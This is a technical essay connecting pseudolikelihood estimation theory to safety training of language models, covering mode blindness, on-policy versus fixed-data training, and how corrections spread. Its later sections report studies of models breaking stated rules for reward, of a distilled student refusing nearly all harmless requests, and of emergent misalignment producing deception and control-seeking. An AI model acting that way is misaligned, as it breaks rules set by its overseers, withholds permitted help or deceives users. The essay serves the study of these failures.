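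Chatterjee proved the main positive result in 2007. For the Ising model without a field, the error of the pseudolikelihood estimate of β shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the log-partition function F(β) grows at least in proportion to N and the interactions are not too large overall. F(β) is the logarithm of the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, measured relative to its value without interaction. It equals KL(u‖p), where u is the distribution of N fair coin flips, so it measures how far the interactions move the model p away from independence.

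*Inference in Ising Models* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2015) extended this to models where F grows more slowly. Under some technical conditions, if near the true β F grows in proportion to some quantity a, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√a. If F stays bounded, no method can estimate β consistently, and even a test between two given values of β still has a substantial chance of error, however large the observation.

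The Curie–Weiss model, in which every pair of variables interacts with the same strength 1/N, shows both outcomes. It changes character at β = 1:

- Below 1, the average of the variables stays near zero, and no consistent estimator of β exists. At β = 0.5, F approaches 0.097 as N grows. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance from fair coin flips then stays below about 0.22.
- Above 1, the average settles near t or −t, where t is the positive solution of t = tanh(βt). Pseudolikelihood estimates β with an error proportional to 1/√N.

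At β = 1.5, for example, t is about 0.86, so 93% of the variables share one value. The calculation also works in reverse. If 930 of 1,000 variables are +1, their average is 0.86, and solving t = tanh(βt) for β gives 1.50.

Weak dependence makes β hard to estimate because each variable's conditional depends on β only through β times the average of the others. If that average is close to zero, changing β barely changes the conditional. When each variable interacts with fewer others, the average of its neighbours varies more, which makes β easier to estimate. For a million variables that each interact equally with 100 others, the error in the estimate of β is of the order of 1/100 when β is below 1 and 1/1,000 when β is above 1.

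Pseudolikelihood estimates β best where the model has two modes, and it does so without needing to know how often each mode occurs. An observation with 930 values of −1 gives the same estimate of β as one with 930 values of +1, because the variables interact in the same way in both modes. A single observation could not reveal the mode weights anyway, since it lies in one mode. Without a field, symmetry makes the weights equal, so they do not need to be estimated. Cai and Shi used the same model at β = 1.5 and then treated the mode weight as unknown. The excess loss from a wrong weight fell exponentially with the visible context. At β = 0.5, where there is only one mode, it fell much more slowly.

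With 1,000 variables and β = 1.5, adding a field of only 0.0027 changes the ratio of the mode weights from 50:50 to 99:1, but changes each variable's conditional probability by less than 0.0004. According to Deb's formula, a pseudolikelihood estimate of the field B from one observation has a standard error of about 0.05 even when β is known, which is about eighteen times the field. The estimate is good by the usual standards of parameter estimation, but it is not useful for determining the weights.

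A thousand independent observations would reduce the standard error to about 0.0015, which still leaves the ratio of the weights uncertain by a factor of about 14. Counting the observations in each mode would determine the ratio to within about 40%. Unlike maximum likelihood, pseudolikelihood makes almost no use of those counts.

Parameters can also be hard to separate when there is only one dominant mode. *Joint estimation of parameters in Ising model* (Ghosal and Mukherjee, 2018) shows that if each pair of variables interacts with a fixed probability, one observation doesn't contain enough information for any method, including pseudolikelihood, to consistently estimate β and B together. Many combinations of β and B produce the same average. For example, an average of 0.3 fits both β = 0.5 with B = 0.16 and β = 0.9 with B = 0.04. Joint estimation becomes possible if each variable interacts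 with only a few others, or if some variables have many more connections than others.

### Which effect matters for a safety constraint

When the violating outputs form a separate mode, as in the twenty-choice example, the violation rate is that mode's weight, so mode blindness matters most. Lower precision matters less, because a language model can generate as many samples as the available compute allows, and a relative efficiency of 0.5 only roughly doubles the number required. Estimating an interaction strength from one long output does not help, because the estimate can be exactly right whether violations make up 1% of outputs or half of them.

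Mode blindness does not affect every constraint. Cai and Shi's sensitivity theorem applies to any division of the outputs into two groups, including compliant and violating outputs. The target distribution makes violations rarer by changing only the weights of these two groups, keeping the relative probabilities within each group fixed. The relevant uncertainty is then whether an output violates the constraint when all but one of its tokens are known.

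In the twenty-choice model, if the rule is that the first choice must be "no", the other nineteen choices don't determine whether the output complies. For a small change in the violation rate, the local discrepancy then contains about 86% of the KL divergence. If the rule is instead that at most ten choices may be "yes", any nineteen choices nearly always determine whether the output complies, and the local discrepancy contains about two millionths of the KL divergence.

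For the same reason, banning a list of words is easier than banning dangerous instructions. When a banned word is hidden, the rest of the sentence often allows a permitted word too. But when a model has written two hundred words of instructions for building a weapon, the kind of answer is still obvious with any one word hidden. The conditional distribution of the hidden word is then nearly the same whether the model gives such answers 1% or 50% of the time. If the training samples contain only refusals, even the contents of the harmful answers hardly affect the loss.

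## Correcting at the model's own samples instead of fixed data

Pseudolikelihood theory assumes a fixed dataset drawn from a true distribution. Safety training has only a model and a rule, with no dataset from the right distribution, and its on-policy samples come from a model that changes with every update. Part of the theory still applies, but it needs a substitute for the true distribution.

### A target built from the original model

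Let p be the original model and v₀ its probability of violating the constraint. To get a target distribution p*, multiply the probability of every violating output by a small factor f, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The target violates the constraint with probability

v* = f v₀ / (1 − v₀ + f v₀)

In the twenty-choice model v₀ is 0.01, so a factor of 1/101 gives v* = 0.0001.

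The factor f needs to be positive because an ordinary language model gives every output some probability, however small. If f were zero, the target would be the original model conditioned on the constraint, which gives violations zero probability. The KL divergence from the model to the target would then be infinite for every such model, good or bad, and a bound on it would be useless. With a small positive f, the divergence stays finite and grows slowly as f shrinks. Making f a thousand times smaller adds only about 0.07 to the divergence of the untrained twenty-choice model.

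Targets of this form also arise in reinforcement learning, which samples outputs from a model, gives each a numerical reward, and makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. Many versions subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Suppose that a compliant output earns 1 and a violating one 0, and that training maximises

J(q) = E[reward] − β × KL(q‖p)

where q is the current model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, restate a known result that the best possible q is proportional to p(y) × exp(reward/β). This is p*, with f = exp(−1/β). A factor of 1/101 corresponds to β = 0.217. They also give the identity

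J(q) = −β × KL(q‖p*) + a constant

so maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence between whole distributions. No local discrepancy comes into it.

Without the penalty, the limit is the target with f = 0. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that under some regularity conditions policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, converges to the fully compliant distribution closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that if the model can represent two distributions, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is not true of neural networks in general.

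### From local agreement to a violation rate

A method that compares only one-token conditionals needs a further step to bound the violation rate. The bound below is a new three-step derivation from known inequalities, not a published theorem.

1. Cai and Shi state approximate tensorisation for a fixed reference distribution and any other distribution confined to outputs the reference can produce. Nothing requires that other distribution to be the data. Let the current model q take its place, with p* as the reference:

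   KL(q‖p*) ≤ C(p*) × D(q, p*)

2. Sort the outputs into two groups, compliant and violating. Merging outputs into groups can only lower a KL divergence. If v is the model's violation probability, then

   v log(v/v*) + (1 − v) log[(1 − v)/(1 − v*)] ≤ C(p*) × D(q, p*)

3. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a looser but simpler statement:

   v ≤ v* + √[½ × C(p*) × D(q, p*)]

The contexts in D(q, p*) come from the model's own samples, so on-policy sampling is the right way to get them for this version of the inequality. A developer can also compute the target's conditionals. At each position, they use a frozen copy of the original model to score every version of the output obtained by varying that token. They then multiply the violating versions' scores by f and divide every score by the new total to get the conditional. The constant here depends on the target, so it stays fixed during training,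 whereas in pseudolikelihood estimation it depends on the model and changes with it.

When the rule and the model are both simple, the bound can be exact. Suppose the twenty choices are independent, each "yes" with probability 0.05, and the rule is that the first must be "no". For a target that breaks this rule 0.05% of the time, the constant is 1 and the local discrepancy is 0.18. Step 2 then gives a violation rate of at most 5%, which is the true rate.

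The two-mode version is much less favourable. The original model's KL divergence from p* is 0.036, but its local discrepancy is only 9.2 × 10⁻⁸. C(p*) is at least 583,000, the ratio given by a distribution made up entirely of violations. If C(p*) is no larger than that, step 2 puts the violation rate below 1.4% and step 3 puts it below about 16%. The true rate is 1%, so both bounds hold and the step 2 bound is not very loose. To guarantee a rate below 0.1%, however, training would have to cut the local discrepancy to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

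Nobody could tell from samples whether it had done so. As before, the conditionals that matter lie between the modes, here around outputs with ten or eleven "yes" choices. The model produces such an output about once in 76 million draws. Even before any training, a developer who estimated the discrepancy from a million samples would have about a 99% chance of getting practically zero.

### What the bound takes for granted

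Ahmed and colleagues' pseudo-semantic loss is not designed to make D(q, p*) small, because it has no target whose conditionals the model should match. The table compares three models with p*. The second is the original model with its violations scaled up until they make up half of all outputs. The last column uses the loss as Ahmed and colleagues define it.

| Model | Violation rate | KL(q‖p*) | D(q, p*) | Pseudo-semantic loss |
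|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 0.036 | 0.00000009 | 0.010 |
| Violations scaled up | 50% | 3.9 | 0.000008 | 0.69 |
| Always twenty "no" choices | 0% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |

The two local measures rank the models in almost opposite orders. The model that has lost all its variety has the lowest pseudo-semantic loss but by far the worst local discrepancy. A low pseudo-semantic loss therefore cannot be used in the bound. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have to train on the discrepancy itself and accept its mode blindness.

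On-policy sampling fixes one fault of pseudolikelihood on fixed, compliant data, which omits the violations that the model itself produces. Since p* gives every output a positive probability, D(q, p*) is zero only if q equals p*. But the second row of the table shows that on-policy sampling achieves little by itself, because the conditionals are already right in the violating mode that the samples reach.

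Consistency does not carry over either. In the classical setting, every new sample comes from the same distribution, so evidence accumulates. On-policy samples come from a model that changes during training, so a low average discrepancy over the run does not bound the final model's violation rate. Bounding that rate requires measuring the discrepancy on fresh samples from the final model. Training can also stop short of the minimum, as it can on fixed data.

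Reinforcement learning on whole outputs avoids the constant because it works on KL(q‖p*) directly. In the toy model, the original falls short of the best possible J by 0.0078, nearly all of it from violations that appear once in a hundred samples. That is often enough to provide a usable signal, but the signal weakens as training succeeds and violations become rarer.

### Violations that sampling misses

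If a region of outputs has probability v, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is (1 − v)ᴺ. When the violating mode has its original probability of 1%, a thousand samples miss it about four times in 100,000. When its probability is 0.01%, a thousand samples miss it 90% of the time and ten thousand miss it 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one violation requires about 3/v samples, or three million for a one-in-a-million violation.

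Training divides its samples among many prompts, which makes this worse. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the rest. With eight answers per prompt and a 1% violation rate, 92% of groups contain no violation. All eight answers then get the same score for compliance, so the rule contributes nothing to the update.

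Rarity would slow training down even if sampling were free. Suppose that only the weight of the violating mode can change, and that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, with no sampling noise and no KL penalty. Let θ be the log-odds of a violation, so that v = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is 1 − v, and its slope with respect to θ is −v(1 − v), so

dθ/dt = −v(1 − v)

Changing θ changes v at a rate of v(1 − v). Multiplying the two gives

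dv/dt = −v²(1 − v)²

One factor of v appears because violations make up only a fraction v of the expectation, and the other appears because a given change in log-odds has little effect on a small probability. When v is small, 1/v grows by about one per unit of time, so v falls roughly as 1/t.

| Reduction in the violation rate | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 50% to 1% | 108 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 905 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 9,005 |
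| 0.01% to one in a million | 990,000 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, each unit of time is about ten updates.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that this is the general pattern. For any finite set of outcomes with a unique best one, the shortfall in expected reward under exact gradients is at most a constant divided by the number of steps. They also prove a matching lower bound: for learning rates up to 1, the shortfall after many steps t is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the second best. (They give each outcome its own parameter, which doubles the speed in the two-outcome case but leaves the 1/t pattern intact.)

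The constant in the upper bound can be very large if the best outcome starts out rare. In one of their examples, three outcomes earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training that starts from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 is close to the optimum after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it drifts towards the second-best outcome and takes more than 7,000 steps to escape. The three outcomes could represent a helpful and safe answer, a refusal, and a violation. A model that rarely gives helpful and safe answers at the start may then learn to refuse long before it learns to help. In problems with many successive decisions, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that the same method can take exponentially long even to get within a constant distance of the best achievable reward.

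Regularisation changes the shape of the curve. Mei and colleagues show that a bonus for entropy makes convergence exponential, though towards a slightly different optimum and at a rate that depends on the smallest outcome probability. The KL penalty acts similarly. If θ* is the log-odds of a violation under p*, the gradient becomes

dθ/dt = −β v(1 − v)(θ − θ*)

Close to the target, the remaining gap in log-odds shrinks exponentially but very slowly. With v* = 0.0001 and β = 0.217, halving it takes about 32,000 units of time.

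These calculations cover only the direct pressure on a rare violation, not what a neural network learns from other outputs. They still explain why a developer may prefer to keep a store of old violations. Ahmed and colleagues collected toxic texts from GPT-2 before fine-tuning, so the texts remained available no matter how rarely the trained model would have written them. However, stored texts may stop resembling the violations the current model would produce.

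### When mistakes compound

The classic argument for on-policy training comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions one step at a time. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares measuring the learner's error in situations the expert reaches with measuring it in situations the learner reaches. If the learner departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because one mistake can put it in situations it never saw in training, where it keeps making mistakes. If its error is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

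In an example they cite, a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, and errs with probability ε when shown the correct previous item. At test time it has to use its own predictions instead. With ε = 0.001 and a sequence of 100 items, the formula they present gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if every prediction started from a correct item.

Their algorithm, DAgger, works as follows:

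1. Train a first model on the expert's own demonstrations.
2. Run the current model and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new model on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the models has an excess cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single model on all the situations collected. The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks. It also depends on keeping old data, while most on-policy training of language models discards its samples after use. DAgger also needs an expert who can supply the right action, whereas a safety rule supplies only a verdict. The closer analogy is therefore on-policy distillation, where a student model writes a response and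 a teacher model provides next-token probabilities at each point in it.

The quadratic factor comes from counting mistakes at T separate steps, but a complete output either violates a constraint or does not, so the total cost is at most 1. The increase in the violation rate can be bounded by starting with a response written by the teacher and handing over to the student one token earlier each time, beginning at the end. If the student's next-token probabilities are within ε of the teacher's on average in the teacher's contexts, each change shifts the distribution of complete outputs by at most ε in total variation. For a response of L tokens, the violation rate therefore rises by at most Lε, even with fixed data. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a quadratic rate for the total variation distance itself, which is more pessimistic than this linear bound. The quadratic penalty remains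 relevant to an agent that takes many actions, each of which can do damage.

Another argument does apply to single outputs. The student may be unable to match the teacher, so ε has a floor. Rohatgi and Block (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They prove that, for any objective in the style of next-token prediction, the trained model can be worse than the best one in its class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. With unlimited computation, some other method could keep this factor constant.

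On-policy contexts have a weakness too, because a student's confused, half-finished answer may be unfamiliar to the teacher, which may then correct it poorly. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between contexts that are relevant to the student and contexts in which the teacher is reliable.

### On-policy and fixed-data training compared

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test for safety in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had safety material throughout its pretraining, and the student was an ordinary model of the same size. One version of the student learned from the teacher's responses, and the other learned from the teacher's corrections to its own responses. They then fine-tuned each student on harmless maths problems, which often erodes safety training, and measured how often harmful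 requests still succeeded on four benchmarks.

| Training of the student | Harmful requests that succeed, before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Distillation on the teacher's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Distillation on the student's responses | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Same, with an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% |

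Before the maths training, the two kinds of distillation were almost equal, so on-policy sampling did little for compliance itself. Its advantage was that the safety lasted, though the last row shows that the choice of teacher mattered just as much for this. The two versions also minimised divergence in opposite directions, from student to teacher in the on-policy version and from teacher to student in the off-policy version, so either the sampling or the direction could be responsible. The advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared once at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful.

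Training on one task can also move a model away from the target by damaging its other abilities. Chen and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on fixed responses with reinforcement learning, using Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and tested it on others, including two safety benchmarks. On an arithmetic puzzle, fine-tuning on fixed responses from a larger model raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler method, did not bring the forgetting back either, although the model learned less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the on-policy data protects the other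 abilities. Fine-tuning on correct responses that the model regenerated only once per pass through the data also kept most of the benefit, so fresh samples at every step were not essential.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions, using on-policy or fixed data, each with and without wrong answers to learn from. The two on-policy methods caused less forgetting and kept the model closer to the original at the same accuracy, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. In a small image-classification task, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for language models.

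But they also found that on-policy sampling is not the underlying cause. In the image task, they could calculate the fully correct distribution closest to the original model. Training on fixed labels from that distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On this view, on-policy sampling is a convenient way to find a nearby solution, and fixed data from the right distribution would work as well or better.

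For a safety constraint, this suggests sampling from the original model, discarding the violations, and fine-tuning on the rest. Those samples come from the original model's distribution conditioned on compliance, which is the compliant distribution closest to the original. Yet Chen and colleagues tried the equivalent for their tasks, training only on the initial model's correct responses, and found severe forgetting. The two results are hard to reconcile completely, though a finite set of responses gives much less information than exact probabilities for ten digits, and a prompt on which the initial model never succeeds contributes no data. Chen and colleagues also found that with a lower learning rate the model forgot less but also learned less.

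Their explanation for the pattern uses two modes, as the twenty-choice example does. They fitted bell curves to a target with an old mode and a new one. When the model was a single curve, training on fixed data from the new mode preserved slightly more of the old one than on-policy training did. When the model had two curves, on-policy training moved one of them to the new mode and left the other largely intact, while fixed data reduced the overlap with the old mode by 12 percentage points. The protection therefore depends on the model having a separate component to move. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another limitation, which is that a loss computed on the student's samples puts little direct pressure on the student to recover modes of the teacher that it never explores. So if a compliant kind of answer disappears during training, it may not come back.

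Two further studies trained models directly against violations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally answered 94.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. It answered 88.8% after training with *PolicyAlign* (2026), a self-distillation method, and 81.6% after supervised fine-tuning. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on workplace tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. With limited permission to use an outside service, the original model broke the rules in 27.1% of attempts. Training on task reward alone raised this to 75.0%, and training with an added penalty of 1 for any violation lowered it to 8.3%. The amount of useful work stayed near the original level.

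The target distribution explains why the penalty must outweigh the extra task reward that violations earn. If violations earn 0.3 more than compliant outputs and β is 0.2, task reward alone multiplies the probability of violations relative to compliant outputs by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. A penalty of 1 changes the factor to exp(−3.5), or about 0.03. Shen did not test a fixed-data version, so the experiment shows that on-policy penalties can work, but not that they work better than fixed-data ones. The penalties worked less well on models that had already learned to break the rules.

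### The choice of on-policy objective

On-policy methods can differ from each other as much as they differ from training on fixed data. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) contrasts distillation that minimises KL(student‖teacher) over complete responses with distillation that compares next-token probabilities separately at each point. The first objective has the same form as KL(q‖p*), with the teacher as the target.

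In one experiment, a Qwen3-1.7B student was trained with a Qwen3-8B teacher on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. Under the whole-response objective, the student came to refuse nearly all the harmless requests. Under the token-level objectives, its refusal rates moved towards the teacher's.

This happens because the whole-response objective's gradient for a first token depends on how far student and teacher disagree about everything that could follow. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models agree about them early on. Helpful answers leave much more room for disagreement, so the student can lower its loss fastest by avoiding them. In a simplified task that requires a sequence of L correct left or right turns, Strauss and colleagues prove that this bias puts nearly all the probability on the wrong first turn after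 a single update. Recovery takes time exponential in L², whereas the number of steps the token-level methods need grows only slightly faster than linearly in L. An objective with the right optimum can therefore shift mode weights in the wrong direction for most of a training run.

Token-level methods must also choose a direction for the KL divergence. If the loss at each point is KL(student‖teacher), the gradient on a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it, so a good token with very low probability gains probability slowly. KL(teacher‖student) lacks that factor, and the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the token's rarity. This helps when the student almost never starts the safe response, but it does not help reduce rare violations. For a choice between two tokens, the gradients that Strauss and colleagues derive imply that both versions lower an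 unwanted token's probability at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that probability. When the student gives the token a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it 0.01%, KL(student‖teacher) is faster by a factor of 4.6.

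## How a correction in one region changes outputs elsewhere

Because a neural network computes every probability from shared parameters, an update made near a sampled output also changes outputs that training never sampled.

For a small update, calculus gives the size of this side effect. Let f(x) be the log-odds that the model breaks the rule in a context x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of its slopes with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that lowers f(x) moves the parameters by −ε∇f(x), where ε is the step size. In any other context z, the log-odds then change by about

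−ε × ∇f(x) · ∇f(z)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If this dot product is positive, the violation becomes less probable at z as well. If it is zero, nothing changes at z, and if it is negative, the violation becomes more probable there. Whether the spread is welcome depends on whether z needed the same correction as x.

### Recovering a whole model from one region

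In some models, correcting one region changes outputs elsewhere in exactly the right way. Jayakumar, Lokhov and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete distributions are learnable from metastable samples*, study Markov chains, such as Gibbs sampling, in which the next state depends only on the current one. When such a chain gets stuck in one region, its samples can look nothing like the full distribution. Jayakumar and colleagues prove that pseudolikelihood can still recover the full model from these samples.

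Write μ for the distribution that the chain would eventually reach, and P(i→j) for its probability of moving from output i to output j in one step. Gibbs sampling and most other samplers in practical use satisfy a condition called detailed balance: for every pair of outputs, μ(i)P(i→j) equals μ(j)P(j→i), so equal amounts of probability flow in both directions. A distribution ν is η-strongly metastable if it misses this condition by at most η in total:

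½ Σ |ν(i)P(i→j) − ν(j)P(j→i)| ≤ η

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of outputs. The simplest example is μ restricted to a region. The flows inside the region still balance, and only those across its border do not, so η equals the region's conductance.

For Gibbs sampling on outputs of n tokens, the central theorem states that

Σᵢ E[TV(ν(· | x₋ᵢ), μ(· | x₋ᵢ))] ≤ n × η

where TV is the total variation distance and the contexts come from ν. The reason is that Gibbs sampling moves between two outputs that differ in one token at rates set by μ's conditionals. If the flows nearly balance under ν as well, ν must give those two outputs nearly the same relative probability as μ does, and a one-token conditional depends only on such ratios.

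In the original twenty-choice model, the set of violating outputs has a conductance of about one in 9.5 million. The total variation distance between the model restricted to this set and the full model is 0.99, almost the maximum. Yet their conditionals differ by only about two millionths, summed over all twenty positions. On samples that are all violations, the original model has a KL divergence of 4.6 but a local discrepancy of only 0.000004, so it would fit poorly under maximum likelihood but almost perfectly under pseudolikelihood.

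A nearly perfect loss does not by itself guarantee accurate parameters. Jayakumar and colleagues prove that guarantee for Ising models in which every pair of variables can have its own interaction strength. Suppose that the interactions and field acting on any one variable add up to at most γ in absolute value. Given

M = 2¹⁰ × e^(8γ) × γ⁴/ε⁴ × log(8n/δ)

samples from an η-strongly metastable distribution of the Gibbs sampler, the estimate of every interaction is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

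ε + 4e^(2γ) × √[(1 + γ) × n × η]

of the truth. More samples reduce ε but not the second term, which is the price of sampling only one region. When mixing takes a time exponential in n, some region has an exponentially small η, so for samples from that region the price becomes negligible in large systems. The sample size is a worst-case figure and not a practical one: with γ = 1, a thousand variables, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is about 370 billion. But it grows only with the logarithm of n, so doubling the number of variables adds about 6%. If each variable interacts with only a few others, a second round of estimation also recovers the fields, with a similar bias.

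The first experiment by Jayakumar and colleagues used the Curie–Weiss model with 5,000 variables, an interaction strength J of 1.2, and a field h of 0.04 that pulls every variable towards −1. By the model's formula, the mode with a positive average has a probability of about one in 10¹¹³, so independent sampling would never produce it. They started Gibbs sampling with every variable at +1, where it stayed stuck in the positive mode, and collected about four billion samples. Pseudolikelihood recovered both J and h accurately from these samples, so the model it produced almost never generates outputs like its training data. Maximum likelihood got the sign of the field wrong because it matches the model's average to the positive average of the samples.

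The other experiment used a spin glass, a model with many competing regions, made of 24 variables with three possible values each. The variables interacted in 36 groups of three. Each group raised the probability of arrangements in which one variable had the value 1 and the other two agreed. Gibbs sampling from random starting points got stuck in improbable arrangements. Jayakumar and colleagues restarted it 16 times, kept every tenth sample, and fitted a model with 72 candidate groups, half of them real. With enough samples, the estimated strengths clearly separated the real groups from the false ones. The task was much easier because the method was given the form of the interaction and a list of candidates that contained every real group.

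### What ties the regions together

These results rest on the same fact as mode blindness, though the two may seem to conflict. Jayakumar and colleagues also prove that a mixture of strongly metastable distributions, in any proportions, is itself strongly metastable, with the average of their η values. Samples with 1%, 50% or 99% violations can therefore all have nearly the same conditionals. This makes it easier to learn the conditionals from badly proportioned samples, but harder to learn the proportions.

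Pseudolikelihood gets the proportions right in the Curie–Weiss experiment because the model has only two parameters, and both act in both modes. A field that pulls variables towards −1 in the positive mode does the same in the negative mode, and together with J it determines the two modes' weights. A third parameter that multiplied the probability of every output with a positive average would have almost no effect on the conditionals inside either mode, so pseudolikelihood would again be unable to detect the weights, as Cai and Shi prove for reweighted modes in general. Jayakumar and colleagues attribute the success partly to the assumptions built into the model class.

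Even with the regions tied together, errors in the parameters limit the accuracy of the weights. In the 5,000-variable model, with J known, an error of 0.001 in h changes the ratio of the two weights by a factor of nearly 600. This was harmless in the experiment because the positive mode is negligible either way, but it would matter for a violating mode with a weight near 1%.

### One rule or two

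The guarantee for Ising models assumes that the true distribution belongs to a class in which the same parameters govern different regions. Nobody chooses a language model's architecture to make this assumption hold for a safety constraint, and the training samples aren't enough to tell whether it does.

To see why, add a twenty-first choice to the toy model. It is "yes" with probability 0.2 whatever the other choices are, and the constraint is that it must be "no". Suppose that every training sample comes from the large mode, and that training lowers the violation rate there to 0.1%. Consider three models that could have been trained this way:

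- The one-rule model has a single parameter for the log-odds of a violation, whatever the first twenty choices are.
- The two-rule model has one parameter for outputs with at most ten "yes" choices among the first twenty, and another for the rest.
- The mixed model adds a shared parameter to a separate one for each region. Gradient descent at equal learning rates moves the shared parameter and the large mode's own parameter equally, so the log-odds in the small mode fall half as far as in the large one.

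| Model | Violations in the large mode | Violations in the small mode | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Mixed | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.11% |
| Two rules | 0.1% | 20% | 0.30% |

If a sample has at most nine "yes" choices among its first twenty, the three models give it and all its one-edit neighbours the same probabilities. No local loss computed on such samples can distinguish the models, however many samples are used. The difference comes entirely from the parameters that the regions share.

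The two-rule model is sometimes better. Suppose the large mode is prose, the small mode is code, and the twenty-first choice is whether to use the word "kill". In prose the word may be part of a threat, but in code it is an ordinary command for stopping a program. A developer who wanted to remove threats would prefer two rules, because a one-rule model corrected in prose would also avoid the word in code and write worse code.

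### Narrow training with broad side effects

Real networks often behave more like the one-rule model than their trainers intended. For example, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed misaligned preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational material. Training on similar code can therefore have different effects elsewhere, depending on the request the code answers.

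Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a two-rule solution, in which a model writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally. Such a solution seems possible, but they found no strong run that matched the training loss and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Their search was limited, so a narrow solution may still exist, but ordinary training apparently doesn't easily produce one.

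The effects of a local correction spread unevenly to other outputs, in a partly predictable pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They then asked 822 unrelated questions and had another model rate how evil the answers were. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far the original model's internal representation of each question was from that of the average training prompt. Questions further from this average tended to get less evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

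That figure somewhat overstates how well the prediction holds, because it uses averages over groups of up to twenty questions and the best-performing layer of each network, though the pattern held in many layers. For the three advice datasets, questions that left more freedom in how to answer also tended to be closer to the training data, so distance may not be the only cause. Still, the result fits the dot-product formula, because contexts that a network represents similarly tend to have similar gradients.

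The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same material as code instead of advice, the code version caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also tested a popular explanation, that different harmful datasets push a network's internal activity in the same direction. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

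Another popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that narrow training brings out a bad one. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this too, because models prompted to play an evil character showed no trend with distance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for such broad generalisation is contested, and reports that the type of misbehaviour depends on the data. Training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice produces harmful recommendations. A single switch between good and bad behaviour would not easily explain this difference.

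*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect to be brittle. A handful of good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an artefact of differences in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A quick recovery may therefore not show that a correction has spread.

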